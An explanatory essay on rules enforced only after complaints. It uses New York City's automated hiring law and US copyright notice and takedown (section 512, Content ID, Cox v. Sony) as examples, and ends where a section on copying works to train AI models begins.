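# Rules enforced only when someone complains, and what that means for AI

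## How a rule enforced by complaints works

A complaint-triggered rule is one that, in practice, is enforced only after someone outside the enforcing body reports a breach. The enforcer may be a government agency, a website or a company. It often has the power to look for breaches itself but rarely uses it. Copyright on the large video and image sites mostly works this way, as do the terms that AI companies set for people who use their models and several recent laws on AI, including New York City's law on automated hiring.

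That law, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023. An employer who uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a New York City job must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Candidates may also ask for an alternative to the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment sent while the city was drafting the detailed rules, described the law as one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

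Suppose a company buys a tool that scores CVs, skips the audit and tells nobody. A woman applies, scores below the cut-off and is rejected. The company has broken the law, but she has no reason to think so, because her rejection looks like any other and the company never gave her the notice that would have alerted her. She is an unaware party, meaning someone harmed by a breach who does not know that it happened or who caused it. She files no complaint, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has nothing to act on.

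New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's work in December 2025 and found much the same situation. According to his announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note to employers from the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years.

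### What silence can mean

Two complaints in two years might be good news. Perhaps few employers use such tools, most of those that do have complied, or their software falls outside the law's definition. In these cases, the rule permits what employers are doing and there is nothing to report. But employers may also be breaking the law without anyone finding out, or an applicant or official may know and have decided not to act. The number of complaints alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

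A division head who reports few violations of the company's code of conduct may run a well-behaved division or may not be looking very hard. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* that the count alone can't show which. The same problem arose in New York, where the department that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed, according to a vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department's count mostly reflected how well it looked for problems, not how many there were.

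Breaches often continue because whoever could act does not, whether by choice, for lack of means or for lack of a complaint. This is called tolerated noncompliance, and the term covers both breaches nobody has found and breaches somebody has decided to overlook. "Tolerated" fits the second kind far better. A copyright owner who sees a fan's video and leaves it up has made a decision, perhaps for a good reason such as free publicity. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls this "tolerated use". The rejected applicant has made no such decision, because they don't know about the breach. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) argues that the same is true of injustice generally. People who seem able to put up with it may only have failed to perceive the injury, and other people can cause that failure.

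These cases need different remedies. More searching will expose undetected breaches, but it won't help when an official already knows of a breach and has no budget to pursue it. If the rule permits the conduct, neither searching nor money will help people who object to it, because they need a different rule.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known defence of waiting for complaints comes from political science. In the early 1980s, critics often said that the US Congress neglected to supervise the federal agencies to which it had given so much power. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these critics were looking for only one kind of supervision, "police patrols", in which legislators or their staff check on agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In the other kind, "fire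 alarms", Congress sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can watch the agencies themselves and raise the alarm when something goes wrong. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lists the parts of such a system as access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help for people who need to act together.

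On this account, alarms are the rational choice. Congress spends little on them because the people doing the watching bear the cost. Alarms also draw on affected people's knowledge, which a distant overseer lacks. Legislators often state a statute's goals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether an agency has departed from them until someone explains how a decision hurt him. Alarms direct attention to the cases constituents care about, whereas a patrol examines a sample of everything, including deviations that bother no one. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress could do few patrols and still keep its agencies accountable.

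In the 1984 argument, legislators want re-election, and alarms save them time by moving the work of finding a breach to other people, who may not be able to do it. In that argument, a breach that draws no complaint also counts as one that does little harm, but the New York applicant is a counterexample. Her case suggests a narrower reading of the argument than the usual one, since access to information was part of the original design. An agency that waits for complaints about a practice that complainants cannot see has adopted only part of that design.

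Later writers have mostly worried about unwarranted complaints. Bawn (1994) observed in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that complainants are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, illustrate the bias with students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. They also describe a crying-wolf problem in the courts, where a dissenting judge with extreme views may call for review of small deviations that the higher court doesn't think are worth the effort of reversing. After enough of these calls, the higher court stops listening.

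According to Bawn's summary of a formal model by Lupia and McCubbins, an overseer has reason to trust a report if the person spent money or effort to make it, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. The first two conditions discourage false complaints by making all complaints harder or riskier to file, so honest people with small claims will drop out too. Learning what happened is also harder for some people than for others. Bawn contrasts organised interests, such as producers with expert staff, with unorganised ones, such as consumers, who have to put in effort before they understand a decision. When harm is spread over so many people that each has little reason to act on it, that effort may never seem worthwhile.

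### From breach to remedy

Felstiner and colleagues divided the early part of the process between a breach and a remedy into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is saying to oneself that an experience was harmful. Blaming is attributing the harm to the fault of another person or organisation. Claiming is telling whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. Their running example is asbestosis. For years, shipyard workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade of installing insulation. They had to see this as a problem before they could hold an employer or manufacturer responsible, and they had to do that before they could ask for compensation.

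"Naming, Blaming, Claiming" argues that most potential complaints are lost early, because people do not notice the injury, do not connect it to anyone's fault, or grumble to friends but never to whoever is responsible. For rules enforced by complaints, it helps to add two steps to these three: knowing that the rule and a way to complain exist, and, at the end, what the enforcer does with the complaint.

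Noticing the harm is the first step and the hardest to study. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have cancer and some of those do not know it. A researcher who wants to find out why some know and others don't must first identify the people who are ill without knowing, but asking about symptoms changes what people perceive. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, thought that many unperceived injuries could never be recorded. Published figures on grievances therefore tend to start with people who have already noticed a harm.

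Tracing the harm to a cause is also difficult, since someone can know that she keeps being rejected and have no idea why. People who blame themselves are less likely to complain, and job-seekers can easily blame themselves. Automated decisions make tracing the cause harder. Lawyers can question a human manager under oath but not a scoring program, and the people it affects cannot probe its reasoning without access to test it, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues. The same paper notes that testing, where allowed, can be unusually exact. If an applicant scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, a tester can change a single input and see whether the new score reaches the threshold.

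Discrimination raises a further problem because the law tends to define it in terms of groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) starts from the observation that one rejected person cannot tell whether their case is isolated or part of a pattern. Even with every document about their own application, they could still lack evidence of a pattern.

Then she has to know that a rule exists, that it covers her and where to complain. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women rang the station with similar stories. They already knew they had been harmed and who had done it, but they learned from the programme that someone could complain and win. Even with that knowledge, some people have no way to complain. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*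 (2026), a remedy requires a party to hold responsible and a party entitled to complain, and a rule can fail to provide one or the other.

Filing a complaint takes time, often courage, and sometimes money. Surveys have measured how often mistreated workers file. Lawyers can reduce the number of complaints further. In one study of consumer disputes that Felstiner and colleagues discuss, lawyers often persuaded clients with small claims that the grievance was not serious or not worth pursuing.

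Finally, somebody must act on the complaint. Agencies short of staff discourage cases, and some prefer cases that raise their prestige. Scholars of fire-alarm oversight long paid little attention to this stage. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that affected groups will always sound the alarm but that scholars knew far less about whether legislators then step in, and stepping in can burden a legislator as much as monitoring would have.

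Real cases do not move through these links in a straight line. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev's review of 572 articles that use the naming, blaming and claiming scheme, describes a process that loops back on itself, with many sorting mechanisms along the way. Someone may file a vague complaint and learn what the rule is from the reply. The chain is still useful for arithmetic, as long as nobody reads it as the history of an actual case.

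The numbers in the following table are invented. Each percentage applies only to the breaches that got past the previous link, so the percentages can be multiplied. For simplicity, each breach has one victim.

| Link | Share that gets through (invented) | Left out of 1,000 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| The victim traces it to a cause | 50% | 250 |
| The victim knows the rule and the channel | 40% | 100 |
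| The victim files a complaint | 20% | 20 |
| The enforcer acts on it | 50% | 10 |

None of the five figures is absurdly low, but only one breach in 100 ends in a remedy. The complaint gap, the number of breaches that nobody reports, is 980. The enforcer has a record of only the 20 complaints. It acted on half of them, so it could fairly describe a 50% success rate in its annual report.

Suppose a reformer now doubles the enforcer's staff, and it acts on every complaint. Remedies rise from 10 to 20, and the extra ten all go to people who had already managed to complain. Felstiner and colleagues had this worry about the "access to justice" reforms of their day, such as small claims courts and waived court fees. If inequality arises in the early stages, help at the late stages goes to those who were already ahead. If everyone who knows the rule were also persuaded to file, the total would rise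 to 100. The other 900 victims dropped out before they reached the point of deciding whether to file.

An average can also hide differences between victims. If the average chance of noticing a breach is 50%, every victim might notice half the time, or half the victims might always notice and the other half never. In the second case, all ten remedies go to the half who notice, and the rule does nothing for the rest. The calculation also changes when a single breach injures thousands of people, since any one of them might report it.

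### How large the penalty would have to be

A rule can work without many remedies if the prospect of a penalty stops people from breaking it. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, that comes down to a short condition. Write *p* for the chance of a penalty, *F* for its size and *G* for the gain from the breach. The penalty deters if

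*p* × *F* > *G*

In the invented chain, *p* is at most 0.01, so *F* must exceed 100 times *G*. To deter a company that saves $10,000 by skipping an audit, the penalty would have to be more than $1 million. If the company also has to hand back the gain when caught, the multiple falls only to 99. Under the New York hiring law, penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to Langley, so a 1% chance of being penalized makes the expected cost $5. Penalties for repeat violations are higher, but the employer has to be caught for those too.

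*Public Outcry and Police Behavior* observes that economic models of deterrence usually reduce enforcement to a single probability, *p*. That probability covers both the chance that someone observes the violation and the later decisions of police and prosecutors. When a rule is enforced only after a complaint, much of *p* depends on what the victim does. An authority may therefore raise *p* more by telling applicants which tool scored them than by hiring another prosecutor.

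A smaller fine than the formula suggests is enough to deter people who dislike risk, as FindLaw's reference entry explains. Large firms have less reason to worry about a single fine. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the likelihood of punishment has more effect than changing its severity, and remarks that no prominent theory of crime helps explain why. If they are right, multiplying a penalty by a hundred to make up for a 1% chance of punishment deters less than the formula predicts.

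Even so, governments are tempted to raise the penalty because raising the probability costs money. Becker cites estimates that public spending on police and courts in the United States in 1965 was roughly $500 for each reported major felony and about $2,000 for each person arrested. Writing a higher penalty into a statute costs almost nothing. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and judges may balk at ruining a company over a missing notice. Many remedies also carry no penalty. If offenders who are caught only have to stop, then *F* is close to zero and they lose almost nothing by starting, even when detection is good.

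No increase in the penalty helps when victims never notice the breach. If the first link is zero, *p* is zero, and so is the expected fine. Even a billion-dollar penalty would not increase the risk that the rejected applicant's complaint poses to the employer who scored her. Only knowledge from another source changes that, whether it comes from an inspection, a disclosure that the employer cannot easily skip, or a whistleblower (someone inside or working with the organisation who reports its breaches).

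### Who pays to find the breach

Finding a breach and tracing it to whoever is responsible takes time, money and skill, and the breach stays hidden unless someone supplies them. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) lists three ways a member of Congress can learn what an agency is doing: monitor it directly, rely on its own report, or listen to an informed third party. The choices here are closely similar, and the paper describes serious drawbacks in each of the three.

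When victims have to find and report breaches themselves, the authority is listening to a third party. A familiar example is notice and takedown, under which a website must remove material after a valid notice but need not look for it beforehand. This approach takes the authority very little work, and it works tolerably well when victims can recognise a breach more easily than anyone else can. It does nothing for victims who are unaware of the breach. Lupia and McCubbins themselves object that a third party has its own interests and may misrepresent what happened.

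Someone other than the victim can do the work. Landes and Posner, in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, examined a proposal by Becker and George Stigler under which private individuals and firms would investigate violations, catch violators and bring the cases, including criminal prosecutions. Professional enforcers would be better at detecting violations than most victims. But enforcers who live on what they recover will pursue the cases that bring in the most money, so they would have little reason to pursue a $500 first violation.

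Pooling reports takes fewer resources. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes using individual reports to discover harm and aggregating them so that they can be acted on. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* presents an algorithm that infers from reports which groups suffer more harm. On real vaccine incident reports and on mortgage decisions, it identified the right groups from comparatively few reports. This does much to solve the problem that a lone applicant can't tell whether she is part of a pattern. But the inference depends on assumptions about who reports and how often, and it can't detect harm to a group whose members never notice it, because they send in no reports.

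One advantage of having the firm or the host detect violations is that it already holds the information. An employer knows which tool it bought, and a website can scan every upload, which no individual could do. But Lupia and McCubbins note that a body reporting on itself may be reluctant to reveal what it knows. Under Local Law 144, the employer must pay for a bias audit and publish a summary, but applicants and the city have to notice when an audit is missing. An employer who ignores the whole law therefore escapes more easily than one who publishes a bad result.

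That leaves the public authority and proactive inspection, which means checking for breaches by sampling, audit or automatic scanning without waiting for a complaint. Direct monitoring takes time and gives up part of the advantage of delegating the work. But an inspector can find injuries that the victims cannot find themselves. Felstiner and colleagues mention house buyers with unfair loan contracts. Anyone could identify these buyers by reading the loan documents, whether or not the buyers suspected anything.

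Random inspection can beat complaints even when it covers few employers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency checks a random 5% of employers each year and recognises and penalises every breach it meets. Then *p* is 0.05, five times its value under the complaint chain, and the penalty need only exceed 20 times the gain. This holds even if no applicant ever notices anything, but it depends on inspectors recognising breaches. The New York department flagged one problem in the 32 published audits and missed at least 17. At that rate, the same 5% sample would give a *p* of about 0.3%, which is worse than waiting for complaints.

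## Copyright notices for material uploaded online

A photographer whose picture turns up on a stranger's web page is better placed to complain than the rejected job applicant in New York. The copy is public, she recognises it as hers, and she knows whether she licensed it. American law on material that users upload relies on this, giving copyright owners a quick way to get copies taken down but leaving them to find the copies themselves.

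### Section 512, step by step

In 1993 a US court held the operator of an online bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that his users had uploaded without his knowledge, although he removed them as soon as he found out. Two years later another court, in a case about Church of Scientology texts, asked instead whether the operator had known enough about the copying and could have stopped it. *A Roadmap to Reform Section 512 of the Copyright Act*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), traces section 512 to this uncertainty about when operators were liable. Congress passed the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

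Under the Section 512 safe harbour, a service that meets certain conditions does not owe damages for its users' infringements. A service may ignore the conditions and lose this protection, but a copyright owner must still prove in court that it is liable. The protection is valuable because damages can be large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an owner who wins can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

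The safe harbour covers four kinds of service: internet access, temporary caching, hosting, and linking or search. Notice and takedown applies only to the last three. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that a company that sells internet access has nothing to take down, because the copying is over by the time anyone notifies it.

If the photographer finds her picture on a hosting site, she can send a notice to the agent the site has named to receive complaints. A valid notice carries her signature and contact details, identifies the photograph, and gives the location of the copy precisely enough for the site to find it. She must also state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she is entitled to act for the owner. The penalty of perjury applies only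 to the last statement, so someone who does represent the owner does not risk it by being wrong about the infringement.

The site must then remove the picture "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in days, and tell the uploader. Nobody decides at this stage whether the photographer is right. If the uploader thinks she is wrong, he can send a counter-notice that gives his name and address, accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court and states, under penalty of perjury, that he believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake. The site forwards this to the photographer and must put the picture back after ten to fourteen business days, unless she has sued him by then.

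Up to this point, the uploader has lost only the upload. The procedure's only penalty comes from a further condition of the site's legal defence, that it adopt and reasonably apply a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute sets no number of strikes, and copyright owners cannot enforce the policy directly. A video producer called Business Casual sued YouTube for failing to close a Russian state broadcaster's channels after three notices, but the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. Techdirt reports that the court treated the policy as part of a defence against infringement suits, so a site does not break the law merely by neglecting the policy.

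Under Section 512, a site also does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement to keep its protection. Enforcement therefore depends on notices, and a vague notice achieves little. In 2025 a judge found that the photographer Michael Grecco's company had failed to make its case against TikTok over 22 pictures. The company alleged that it had sent several notices, but not when it sent them or how they identified the copies, according to Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*. Because a notice has to identify where a copy is, the procedure also does not work against copies that outsiders cannot see, such as those an AI company makes to train a model.

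### How much a host has to know

A host can also lose its protection without receiving any notice. It must remove material once it actually knows that the material infringes, or once it is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. On a broad reading, any site whose managers know that a good share of the uploads are pirated would have red flag knowledge.

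The media company Viacom tested that reading when it sued YouTube for more than $1 billion in 2007. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York held that both kinds of knowledge must concern specific infringing items. If general awareness were enough, a host would have to search for infringing items, and the statute exempts hosts from searching. Hosts also lose protection if they profit directly from infringement they have the "right and ability to control". Because every host can delete files, the court held that control must mean more than the ability to do so. The federal appeals court for the western states read the statute the same way in 2013.

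After *Viacom*, a host that suspects some of its uploads infringe copyright has little legal reason to check, because it must remove any infringing files its staff find. ICLE complains that the courts have merged red-flag knowledge into actual knowledge and pushed hosts towards reacting to files one at a time. It would instead ask what a reasonable person in the business of hosting user uploads would infer, even without a notice.

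The best argument for the court's reading is that a host often cannot tell an infringing clip from a licensed one. NBC told YouTube in 2006 to remove its programmes, then changed its mind and began supplying clips of *Saturday Night Live* itself, so the same sketch could be infringing one month and authorised promotion the next, and only NBC knew which. The owner is much better at knowing whether a copy is authorised, but the host holds every file and is usually better at finding copies. Under *Viacom*, both tasks fall to the owner.

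### Tolerated use

A copyright owner who has found a copy may also leave it up, which Tim Wu calls "tolerated use". Enforcement may cost more than it would bring in, or the owner may not care enough to act. The owner may want the goodwill of fans, or expect the copy to increase sales of the original.

Wu's *Tolerated Use* (Slate, 2007) describes how Guyz Nite, a comic rock group, made a video for its song "Die Hard" entirely from clips of the *Die Hard* films. 20th Century Fox's legal department ordered YouTube to take it down. Then the marketing department offered to pay the band to put it back up, and Fox invited the band to the premiere of the fourth film. Because lawyers want control while marketing departments want exposure, media firms had begun to wait to see whether an infringement did any harm before acting on it.

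According to an essay quoted on Mises Wire, copyright owners like the takedown procedure in section 512 more than they admit, because they can leave a clip up to build interest and still have it removed whenever they choose.

According to *Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008), copyright is on paper a property right that lets the owner veto copying. In practice, people copy first, and the owner decides afterwards whether to object by giving notice. Wu calls this an "opt-in" system because the owner has to choose to enforce the right. Earlier waves of mass infringement mostly ended with compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work at a set price. Tolerated use has no price, and the user has no assurance that it will last.

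Wu's remedy is a "copyright no action policy", in which an owner announces in advance which uses it will not pursue. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission do something similar when they tell firms that they will not recommend enforcement action against a described transaction. A studio might promise to leave non-commercial fan art alone while reserving its rights over merchandise. Fans could then rely on a published promise, and the owner would not have to license them one by one. *Frozen, FanFic, and a Flexible Approach for Fair Use* also recommends flexible no-action policies, because companies such as Disney and Viacom already tolerate much of what fans make. The weakness is that the owner sets the terms and may choose not to issue a policy at all.

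When Wu gave a talk on the subject in Germany in 2007, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked from the audience, "Why should we tolerate tolerated use?" Lessig objected to making fan art illegal and then trying to ignore it. He argued that people who care about free expression should fight to take most non-commercial uses out of copyright law altogether, so that those uses no longer depend on the owner's tolerance. Wu conceded much of this. He agreed that it is hard to defend a system that threatens fans with massive fines while encouraging their work. But he thought reform was out of reach because large media companies are few, well organised and have much to gain from Congress, while people who make fan sites are too scattered to have lobbyists.

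The history of Harry Potter fan sites supports Lessig. In 2001, lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran them. A few years later, the studio was inviting the woman who ran a leading site to its premieres, though the site was still full of unlicensed images. Sites that explored the erotic side of the stories kept receiving orders to close. The same law applied to all of these sites, but enforcement depended on how the copyright owner felt about the content, which fans could not look up.

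Grynberg (2011), in *Property Is a Two-Way Street*, also thinks that everyday activities should not depend on the "potentially fickle toleration" of copyright owners, but wants courts to provide the remedy. They could infer permission from what people reasonably expect to do with their own computers and from how owners have behaved, and owners would have to take clear steps to withdraw that permission. This might avoid the political obstacle Wu described, though users would learn the limits only as cases were decided.

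### Searching site by site

Other owners want every copy removed. They have to find each copy and send a notice for its address, and the uploader can post the file again somewhere else. Large owners therefore hire specialists who search and send notices automatically. *Annemarie Bridy* (Tushnet, 2015), a set of notes on a talk and its discussion, records an enforcement specialist's claim to have taken down 1.8 billion pieces of content in the previous year. By late 2024, copyright owners had asked Google to remove about ten billion web addresses from its search results since it began counting, and *No Safe Harbor* (Corwin, 2026) puts the number of DMCA notices in the billions. Like the New York department's count of faulty audits, these totals partly depend on how thoroughly people search, and they rise when senders buy better software.

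The messaging app Telegram shows why copyright owners have to keep searching for infringing copies. Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, studied 1,057 Telegram channels that shared pirated films and television between December 2023 and January 2026. The channels offered 19,033 titles and drew more than 4.85 billion views. In 74 channels that the researchers read by hand, 54 posts advertised a backup channel in case the first one disappeared. Another 128 sent viewers through several channels before they reached the file, and a notice against one channel removes only one link of such a chain. The researchers estimated the owners' losses at $17.49 billion or more, a figure that depends heavily on how many of those viewers would otherwise have paid.

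Better detection did help. The team built software that looked for new piracy channels and wrote up the evidence for people who could act on it. Over 61 days, this got 524 previously unknown channels and 71 bots removed.

Copyright owners conclude that whoever runs the site should search for infringing material. In one academic proposal, Lital Helman and Gideon Parchomovsky would give the safe harbour only to hosts that use the best filtering technology available, as determined by the US Copyright Office. Hosts would then screen uploads before anyone saw them, which Katyal and Schultz (2016) regard as perhaps the proposal's greatest departure from current law. Congress had expected something milder in Section 512, which refers to standard technical measures that hosts and owners would develop together. According to ICLE, none had emerged in nearly a quarter of a century.

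### Content ID

YouTube went further than the statute required. Since 2007 it has run Content ID, which compares every upload with reference copies of films and recordings supplied by their owners. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, tracks its audience, or runs advertisements and pays the owner a share, depending on what the owner chose in advance. The advertising option lets owners earn money from uses they previously tolerated for nothing. Fox, for example, could now leave a video like Guyz Nite's online and collect a share of the advertising revenue without contacting the band.

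Content ID raises the chance of detection in the deterrence condition to nearly one for a plain copy of a registered work, without anyone having to notice the copy. It inspects uploads proactively, although the owner must first supply a copy of the work for comparison. Determined copiers can still evade it. Business Casual alleged that the Russian broadcaster had removed the watermark and colour from its footage, which let the clips get past YouTube's software.

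Most copyright owners cannot use the system. YouTube admits those who hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that its users often upload, which in practice means studios, record labels, broadcasters and the agents who represent smaller owners. Someone who made one popular clip doesn't qualify, and neither does a musician who has licensed the same backing track to fifty people, because the software could not tell the licensees' videos from a pirate's. Owners outside the system can send an ordinary notice through a web form, and YouTube offers many established creators a simpler tool that looks for reposts of their own videos. The cost of detecting copies has therefore fallen most for the companies that could best afford it.

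YouTube and the large copyright owners made these arrangements by private agreement. In *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, Sag (2017) calls such deals "DMCA-plus" and argues that they now influence what people can post more than copyright law does. The law allows fair use, which includes quoting a film to review or mock it. Software that matches sounds and pictures finds the quotation but cannot judge its purpose.

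It is hard to say how often copyright claims are wrong. YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. That low rate could be evidence of accuracy, as YouTube can argue, or of a complaint gap, in which uploaders leave wrong claims undisputed. Uploaders won 60% of the disputes, so it is unlikely that all the undisputed claims were right.

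### Wrong and dishonest notices

Notices sent under the statute are sometimes mistaken too. The main study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They interviewed and surveyed hosts and copyright owners, then drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that companies had passed to Lumen, a public archive of such notices, over six months in 2013. They read each sampled request and looked at the material it targeted. About one in 25 requests targeted material that plainly was not the work the sender had named. Counting other problems, such as unclear identification or a plausible case for fair use, they had doubts about the validity of nearly 30%. In a separate set of requests to Google's image search, the share was 70%, though one sender accounted for much of it.

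Many of the questionable requests may have concerned real infringement that the sender described badly. Nearly all the sampled requests also went to Google's web search, so the shares may differ for notices sent to hosts. Even the lower figure, one in 25 of 108 million requests, amounts to more than four million requests in six months aimed at the wrong material. The specialist in Tushnet's notes admitted that fair-use analysis was impossible at that volume.

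Other senders misuse notices on purpose. In one autumn, someone using the name "Sacha Go" filed dozens of notices against shops that sold perfume through the e-commerce company Shopify. According to Techdirt, Shopify concluded that all of them were false. Each notice counted as a strike under Shopify's repeat-infringer policy, and enough strikes close a shop, so the one real penalty in section 512 was being used against competitors. Reputation managers use notices to remove articles that embarrass their clients. Other people send them for sympathetic reasons that have little to do with copyright, such as removing an intimate picture of themselves.

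The statute gives victims of a bad notice two remedies, including the right to sue a sender who knowingly misrepresented the infringement. Berrier describes this right as a deterrent that Congress built into the procedure. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states held that senders must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that they are protected if they honestly believe the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. A firm that sends millions of automated notices will seldom know that a particular one is wrong.

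The other is the counter-notice, which is itself a complaint procedure and can fail at every step described in the previous section. The uploader must learn of the removal, know that he may object, and be willing to swear to his view of copyright law and give the other side his name and address. Sag's examples of abuse include terrorists who used the system to track down their critics on YouTube. Very few uploaders object, so most material that is taken down stays down, including material that was lawful. The people who would have watched it are unaware parties, since they never learn that it was there.

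Objecting can also take too long to be useful. In October 2008 John McCain's presidential campaign lost several videos from YouTube because they contained short clips of news footage. The campaign had lawyers and a strong fair-use argument. Its general counsel asked YouTube to review notices against candidates' videos before acting on them, but according to Seltzer YouTube insisted on the waiting period of ten to fourteen business days. "10 days can be a lifetime in a political campaign," the counsel wrote. YouTube had sound reasons to wait, because the safe harbour protected it if it followed the procedure, and judging fair use itself would have put that protection at risk.

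### What *Cox v. Sony* leaves of the incentive

That calculation assumes that a company takes a risk by ignoring a notice. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced that risk considerably. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels had sent the internet provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music files. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. During those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

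All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that under the doctrine of contributory infringement, a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide a service while knowing that customers use it to infringe is not enough. The labels argued that a safe harbour would be pointless if companies faced no liability outside it, and the Court replied that the DMCA only creates defences. Justice Sotomayor, who would have left room for other forms of liability, warned that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", since internet providers now have little reason to act on what they know.

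The warning seems right for companies that only sell internet access, but hosts are in a different position. Ochoa points out that hosts store the copies, so they may be liable as direct infringers, and that *Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which applies to companies that profit from infringement they could stop. Neither kind of liability depends on intent. A host that follows the takedown procedure is protected from direct, vicarious and contributory claims, so hosts still have a strong reason to comply.

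The law is less settled for hosts that ignore notices. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let Grecco's company proceed with its suit against Twitter, which had allegedly done nothing about notices covering 111 photographs. The judge reasoned that Twitter, by leaving the pictures up after the notices, had displayed them itself, which is direct infringement and so outside *Cox*. Goldman thinks an appeals court could reverse every part of that decision, and notes that in June 2026 another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube. FKKS's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* distinguishes the two cases by effort, since Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter, if the allegations are true, ignored specific notices.

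Even a doubtful claim can be worth a host's attention. The judge ruled that the claims over 38 of the 111 photographs were filed too late, which leaves 73. If Twitter lost, statutory damages for these could range from $54,750 to $10.95 million. At the upper figure, even a 5% chance of losing has an expected cost of more than half a million dollars, far more than the cost of deleting 73 pictures. The calculation is different for a company that receives millions of notices and expects few of the senders to sue. Owners also have to be able to afford a lawsuit, and a host can guess which ones can.

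Practising lawyers expect less upheaval than Justice Sotomayor did. Suzanne Hengl of Baker Botts told Bloomberg Government that the ruling was no "get-out-of-jail-free card" for platforms that ignore notices. Shira Perlmutter, the US Register of Copyrights, was more worried. In May 2026 she told Congress that the ruling had reduced internet companies' incentives to curb infringement and that it might be time to amend the law (Complete Music Update, *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law*, 2026). Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replied that the Court had not approved of piracy or told providers to ignore it. So far the dispute is about predictions. A fall in the share of notices that hosts act on would support Perlmutter's concern.

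The ruling also affects companies whose tools produce the copies. The image generator company Midjourney has cited it in trying to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, who answer that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Perlmutter has supported proposals in Congress that would let courts order internet providers to block piracy sites without finding the providers at fault, as Robertson (2026) reports in *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy*. Such an order would bind a provider regardless of what it knew or intended, but someone would still have to find the site and ask for the order.

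## Works copied to train AI models

A section 512 notice must include the location of the copy. A novelist whose book an AI company has copied for training cannot give that location, because the copy is on the company's own servers. She will not know about the copy unless somebody tells her.

A novelist can find few clues in a finished language model that it was trained on her book. Training means feeding the model text and adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next word. This doesn't store the novel as a file in the model, though a model sometimes memorises a passage well enough to repeat it. The German music rights society GEMA used simple prompts to get song lyrics out of OpenAI's models, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that the models themselves contained copies. But most works leave no such trace, and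 a model that can summarise a novel may have learned about it from reviews.

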